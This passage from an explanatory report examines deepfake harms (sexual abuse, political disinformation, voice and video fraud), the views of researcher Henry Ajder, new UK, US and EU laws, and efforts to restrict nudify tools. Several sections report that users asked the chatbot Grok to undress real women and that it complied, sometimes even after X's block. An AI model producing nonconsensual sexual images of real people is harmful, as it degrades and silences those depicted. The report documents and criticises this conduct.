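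This operation would have been extraordinary in 2019, when Deeptrace found 622 non-sexual deepfakes in total. But one person can play a video more than once, and Steel and colleagues measured reach, not changes in opinions or votes. They also do not know who ran the network or why. Although it was active during the US midterms of November 2026, 84% of its videos were about Canada, so it provides little evidence about the role of deepfakes in the American result.

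### Fraud

In 2019 Ajder and colleagues reported one fraud that caused a financial loss. In March of that year, the head of a British energy firm sent $243,000 to a Hungarian account after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the loss and said the voice was synthetic, but nobody released a recording to prove it. Ajder told TechInformed that he had seen many such cases in 2019 and that companies often kept the evidence private.

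In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a much larger case. An employee of a company later named as the engineering firm Arup had transferred HK$200 million, about $25 million, after a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. That is around a hundred times the 2019 loss. Cases like these show how much one successful fake can cost, but adding them up would not give the total lost to deepfake fraud.

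### Four yardsticks

Sexual deepfakes far outnumber political and fraudulent ones. The Canadian case involved 3,201 videos in three months, and Cui and colleagues found more than 24,000 sexual fakes in 41 days on a single forum board, not counting anything made with Grok or on Telegram. However, such counts understate the other harms. A fraudster needs only one convincing call, and nobody uploads a copy of it. The Gabon and Malaysia videos are among the most serious political cases, but they would not count as deepfakes if they were real.

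Ajder's claim is also strong when judged by harm to victims, at least in comparison with political deepfakes. Millions of people may have watched the Canadian videos, but seeing a false story about tariffs harms someone much less than finding a fake nude of themselves circulating at work or school. The comparison with fraud is less certain, because someone who loses money to a caller may never learn that the voice was cloned.

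Lists of incidents can rank these harms differently. In Resemble AI's tally, most of the misuse fell into categories other than sexual abuse. But sexual abuse is especially likely to be missing from lists that depend on public reports. In UNICEF's surveys, children reported fewer than 1% of cases of technology-facilitated sexual abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about more than 40%. Companies also hide frauds, but a loss of $25 million is harder to conceal.

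Fraud almost certainly causes the largest financial losses, but money lost is also the worst measure of the harm to victims of sexual abuse. Jodie received £100 in compensation, which paid for one therapy session. An insurer reimbursed the energy firm, but nobody could promise Jodie that the images of her were gone.

Political deepfakes arguably damage institutions more than sexual deepfakes or fraud do, mainly because of the liar's dividend. Courts and journalists rely on recordings, so doubt about whether recordings are real also harms people who have never seen a deepfake. There is still little evidence of how large this damage is, and the ranking is based more on what could happen than on measured effects. Ajder's complaint about hypothetical dangers therefore still partly applies, even though he changed his mind in 2024.

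This last measure also shows a problem with treating sexual and political deepfakes as separate issues that compete for attention. The Malaysian video was a sex tape used as a political weapon, whether or not it was real. Mahr describes sexual deepfakes of Kamala Harris and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, which many observers have seen as attempts to discredit and silence women in public life. The abuse of Ayyub had the same aim. A researcher who files these cases only under pornography or only under disinformation will undercount the political harm or miss the sexual abuse.

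If such attacks drive women out of politics or journalism, the public loses representatives and reporters as well. Anne Craanen, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, says in its *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) that people whose faces appear in these images often feel silenced and may step back from public life. The British broadcaster Narinder Kaur has said more than 20 pornographic fakes of her circulated on X even though she repeatedly reported them to the police, according to Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Utterly Degraded'* (2026). Such individual cases and expert testimony make the threat to public life credible, but they cannot show how many women have left their jobs or decided never to stand for office.

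## Criminal offences and platform action

In 2019 Ajder told the European Science-Media Hub that existing laws covered much of the harm from deepfakes, or could cover it with amendments. By 2021 he wanted explicit criminal offences for deepfake image abuse. His main reason, he told Jezebel, was that the state prosecutes crimes, while a victim has to bring and pay for a civil case herself. He still thought police could charge some offenders under existing laws on harassment or indecent communications.

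British experience supports the later view. The lawyer Danielle Reece-Greenhalgh writes in *Deepfakes and the criminal law* that police and prosecutors spent years trying to use harassment, stalking and malicious communications laws against the trade in sexual deepfakes of adults, with only intermittent success. Ajder told Angler that new offences were "by no means a silver bullet" either, because abusers are often anonymous and may live in another country.

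### Should making a fake be a crime?

People agree much less about someone who makes a fake nude, shows it to nobody and never intends to. The philosopher Carl Öhman calls the problem the "pervert's dilemma". Most people think it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of a woman, but few think it is wrong to fantasise about her. If nobody else ever sees the image, it is hard to say what makes the two cases different. Öhman argued that we should not judge the act in isolation, because sexual deepfakes as a whole help to degrade women as a group. That may explain why making one is wrong, but it doesn't follow that the state should punish it.

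Ajder leaned towards condemning private creation. He told Jezebel that it violates the person's dignity and creates something that could do a great deal of harm. But he did not insist that it be a crime, and said only that if it stayed legal, it should be strongly discouraged. His interview with Angler the same year is inconsistent on this point. He first described the conduct to punish as sharing or "creating to share", which excludes private creation, but then said that awareness campaigns should present creating or sharing such images without consent as a crime, which would cover images the creator never shares.

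Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, has made a fuller case for a creation offence. She argues that a deepfake, unlike a private fantasy, is a file that can be released deliberately, by accident or through hacking. She compares making one to voyeurism, which most countries punish whether or not the voyeur shows anyone the recording. She also expected the offence to put pressure on companies, since a website for making illegal images has no lawful purpose.

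The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended against a "making" offence because it thought the offence would be difficult to enforce and that a sharing offence would deal with the most harmful consequences. Reece-Greenhalgh adds that police would have to prove that a suspect made an image rather than just received it. They would probably find most images while searching a device for some other reason, and many of the makers would be teenage boys. McGlynn replies that plenty of crimes are hard to enforce, and that police and prosecutors already have guidance that limits the use of criminal law against young people.

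Critics also say that a creation offence restricts free expression. McGlynn answers that this right is not absolute and that fear of deepfakes already silences women. Her second point has some support from the teenagers who told Common Sense Media that they now post fewer pictures of themselves.

The Law Commission's practical objection is weaker now than when most makers worked alone on their own computers, because someone who pays a nudify website or asks for a fake on a public forum leaves a record. The moral disagreement remains, because it is about whether the wrong is making the image without consent or what happens to it afterwards.

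### What the laws cover

In England and Wales, the government's first version of the offence, which the minister Sarah Sackman set out in *Government amendment at report stage* (2025), required proof that the maker wanted sexual gratification or meant to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim. McGlynn argued that having to prove a motive discourages police from investigating, and the final offence dropped this requirement. It requires only that the victim did not consent and that the maker did not reasonably believe she had.

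| Law | Who is liable | For what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing offence, England and Wales | Anyone who shares an intimate image, or threatens to | Doing so without consent, whether the image is real or fake | In force |
| Creating and requesting offences, England and Wales | The maker, and anyone who asks for the image | A fake intimate image of an adult, without consent | In force since 6 February 2026 |
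| Ban on nudify tools, UK Crime and Policing Act | Makers and suppliers, including company officers who consent or connive | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| Take It Down Act, US | People who publish intimate images, and platforms | Publishing without consent; failing to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Crime since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
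| Directive on violence against women, EU | People who make a fake sexual image and then publish it | Doing so without consent, where serious harm is likely | Member states have until June 2027 to adopt it |

Asking for a deepfake intimate image is a crime even if nobody makes it, as the minister Alex Davies-Jones explained in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026). The maximum penalty for creating or requesting one is six months in prison, an unlimited fine or both, according to Reece-Greenhalgh. Parliament passed these offences in 2025, but they were not yet in force that winter, when users were asking Grok to undress women. On 15 January, Davies-Jones signed the order to bring them into force, citing public concern over the previous weeks. Scotland and Northern Ireland were still considering a similar law, according to the online-safety charity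 SWGfL.

Jess Phillips, a Home Office minister, noted in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) that the government announced its ban on nudify tools on 18 December 2025, before the worst of the Grok episode. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers a tool if a reasonable person would consider that it was made or supplied for creating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. A hosting company that unknowingly stores such a tool commits no offence if it acts promptly once it finds out.

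A purpose-built undressing site would struggle to use the "reasonable steps" defence. The difficult cases will be general image editors with weak safeguards, whose makers can say they built them for something else. The Home Office's police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), came out only on 15 October, more than three months after the ban took effect.

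The same Act requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours and creates personal criminal liability for failing to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The American law has the same time limit, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Free-speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that people could abuse the procedure to have lawful material taken down. The American and EU measures don't cover people who make a fake and keep it, or punish companies merely for supplying a nudify tool.

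### After a report to the police

Ajder's argument that the state should prosecute depends on police taking the case. The broadcaster Narinder Kaur's repeated reports did not stop fakes of her from circulating on X. This is one person's account, but the domestic-abuse charity Refuge has found similar problems. In its *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* (2026), some women whose abusers had threatened to share intimate images say officers told them that police could act only after the images had been shared. The officers were wrong, because threatening to share such images had been a crime for years.

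Refuge's findings cover both real and fake images, which are hard to separate. Asked in a parliamentary question how many sexual deepfakes people had reported to police, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones pointed in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) to published figures on threats to share intimate images, a different and wider category. Police in England and Wales opened an online reporting service in February 2026, according to the NPCC's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse* (2026). This makes reporting easier, but Kaur's problem came after she had reported.

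### Friction

Ajder's other remedy is friction, by which he means making abusive tools harder to find, reach and pay for. He doesn't believe anyone can eliminate them. "You can't regulate mathematics", he told Jezebel. The code is public, developers can rebuild it, and many abusive tools are adapted from harmless ones. When one site closes, others replace it, as happened with DeepNude.

He therefore wants many companies to act at the same time. App stores and platforms should remove the tools, including disguised ones. Hosting companies should respond to reports, and internet providers could block known sites that remain. This would push the tools towards the dark web, where a determined abuser could still find them but most people would not. The plan depends on most users being casual and giving up easily.

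Ajder also warned Angler that public awareness campaigns are "a double-edged sword", because they can introduce people to tools they had not heard of. He told Jezebel that DeepNude went offline because press coverage had brought it so much traffic. Grok may be another example, since requests to it peaked when media attention did. But journalists were also responding to the abuse, so the timing does not show how many users the coverage brought in.

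### Testing friction

Friction showed little sign of working in autumn 2025. Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates digital deception, found that ten leading nudify websites received more than 10 million visits in October, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million, over twice its earlier monthly average. Meta, which Ajder advises, was supposed to be one of the companies creating friction, but Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on its platforms that year.

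The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) searched more widely in March 2026. Its *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identifies 181 websites, the ten largest of which had 161 million visits between December and February, or about 54 million a month. That is five times Indicator's figure, but it is not evidence of fivefold growth, because ISD also included face-swap sites and general image editors that people could misuse.

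In about half of the visits to the ten largest sites in ISD's study, people typed the address or used a bookmark. Another quarter of visits came from search engines, while social media and display advertising together accounted for about 6%. Banning advertisements would do little to stop existing users, though it might reduce the number of new users. Search engines look like a better target. Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to nudify tools on the first page of results, while all six AI chatbots that ISD tested, including Grok, refused to list any.

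Internet providers had not shut British users out either. On 1 April, two months after the creation offence came into force, 163 of the 181 sites on ISD's list appeared to be accessible from the UK. McGlynn had hoped that the law would make sites withdraw, and in 2024 the largest deepfake pornography site and a nudify app did block British visitors after the government proposed the offence. The April check took place before the ban on supplying tools, so it cannot show whether the ban is working.

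App stores are the best evidence that pressure can work, although it took several attempts. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found more than 100 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could digitally undress women, and each company removed more than two dozen. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* describes a second check that spring, which found new apps, 31 of them rated suitable for minors. Apple's search box also suggested terms that led to some of the new apps. After the researchers and Bloomberg contacted the companies, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

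ISD searched the same stores in March and found many nudify apps. When it repeated the searches in June, it found none. Results for search terms like "undress" have improved, but that does not cover face-swap and photo-editing apps that avoid such words. Britain's Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, does not fully cover app stores, so finding these apps still depends largely on outsiders checking.

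Two companies served most of the 181 nudify sites. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, served 104, and Vercel served 28. ISD says there is no suggestion that the companies knew how these sites were using their services. If both refused to serve nudify sites, they would disrupt nearly three-quarters of the list. But operators can move quickly, and many run several sites in case they lose one, so the hosts would have to act together and keep doing so.

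Payments are harder to block. Many sites displayed the names of familiar card processors, but when ISD examined 28 sites, it found card payments going through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which hides the seller from the bank. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Revolut.

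Ajder accepts that none of these measures would reach people who download an open-source model and run it at home, as some users on the forum 4chan do. The evidence suggests that companies can make the tools harder to find, but that few had kept trying for long.

### Grok and the regulators

Grok is the most favourable case for friction because one company controlled both the model and the platform. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026, two days before X announced its block on putting real people into revealing clothing. According to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*, the block applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". This limit supports McGlynn's view that criminal law changes what platforms do. Musk called British moves against the service an excuse for censorship.

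AI Forensics' samples suggest that abuse on X fell sharply within days. ISD counted more than 33,000 posts in February asking Grok to change a woman's appearance and more than 15,000 in March, down from a far higher peak around New Year. Cases confirmed by Fontana and colleagues show that Grok still sometimes complied in those months, although ISD thought it had stopped. Nobody has measured how many users moved to another tool.

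Regulators have been slower than X. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to disrupt its business. *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act* (2026), Ofcom's reply to a freedom of information request early in the year, confirmed that Ofcom had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI. On 14 October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case. It has acted against smaller companies, and fined the pornography provider AVS Group £1 million for inadequate age checks (RPC, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*).

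RPC also reports that the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Britain's Information Commissioner also started an investigation. In January, Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation of X to cover Grok's sexualised images. Public pressure and the threat of penalties may have influenced X's decisions that month, but X made its main changes before any of these regulators reached a finding.

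### Ajder's influence on policy

According to his Cambridge profile, Ajder has done advisory work for the UK government, which suggests that officials have listened to him, but not that any law exists because of him. In her letter on the creation offence, Sackman credits Parliament's Women and Equalities Committee and the Crown Prosecution Service. Neither she nor Davies-Jones mentions Ajder, but ministers rarely list everyone who influenced them, so this is weak evidence that he had no influence. The offence also goes further than he was willing to go in 2021.

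Ajder's influence on the debate is easier to document. A member of the Northern Ireland Assembly was still quoting the 96% figure more than six years after Ajder and his colleagues published it. His research has also had at least one direct result outside politics, the closure of the face-swap site he reported to Karen Hao.
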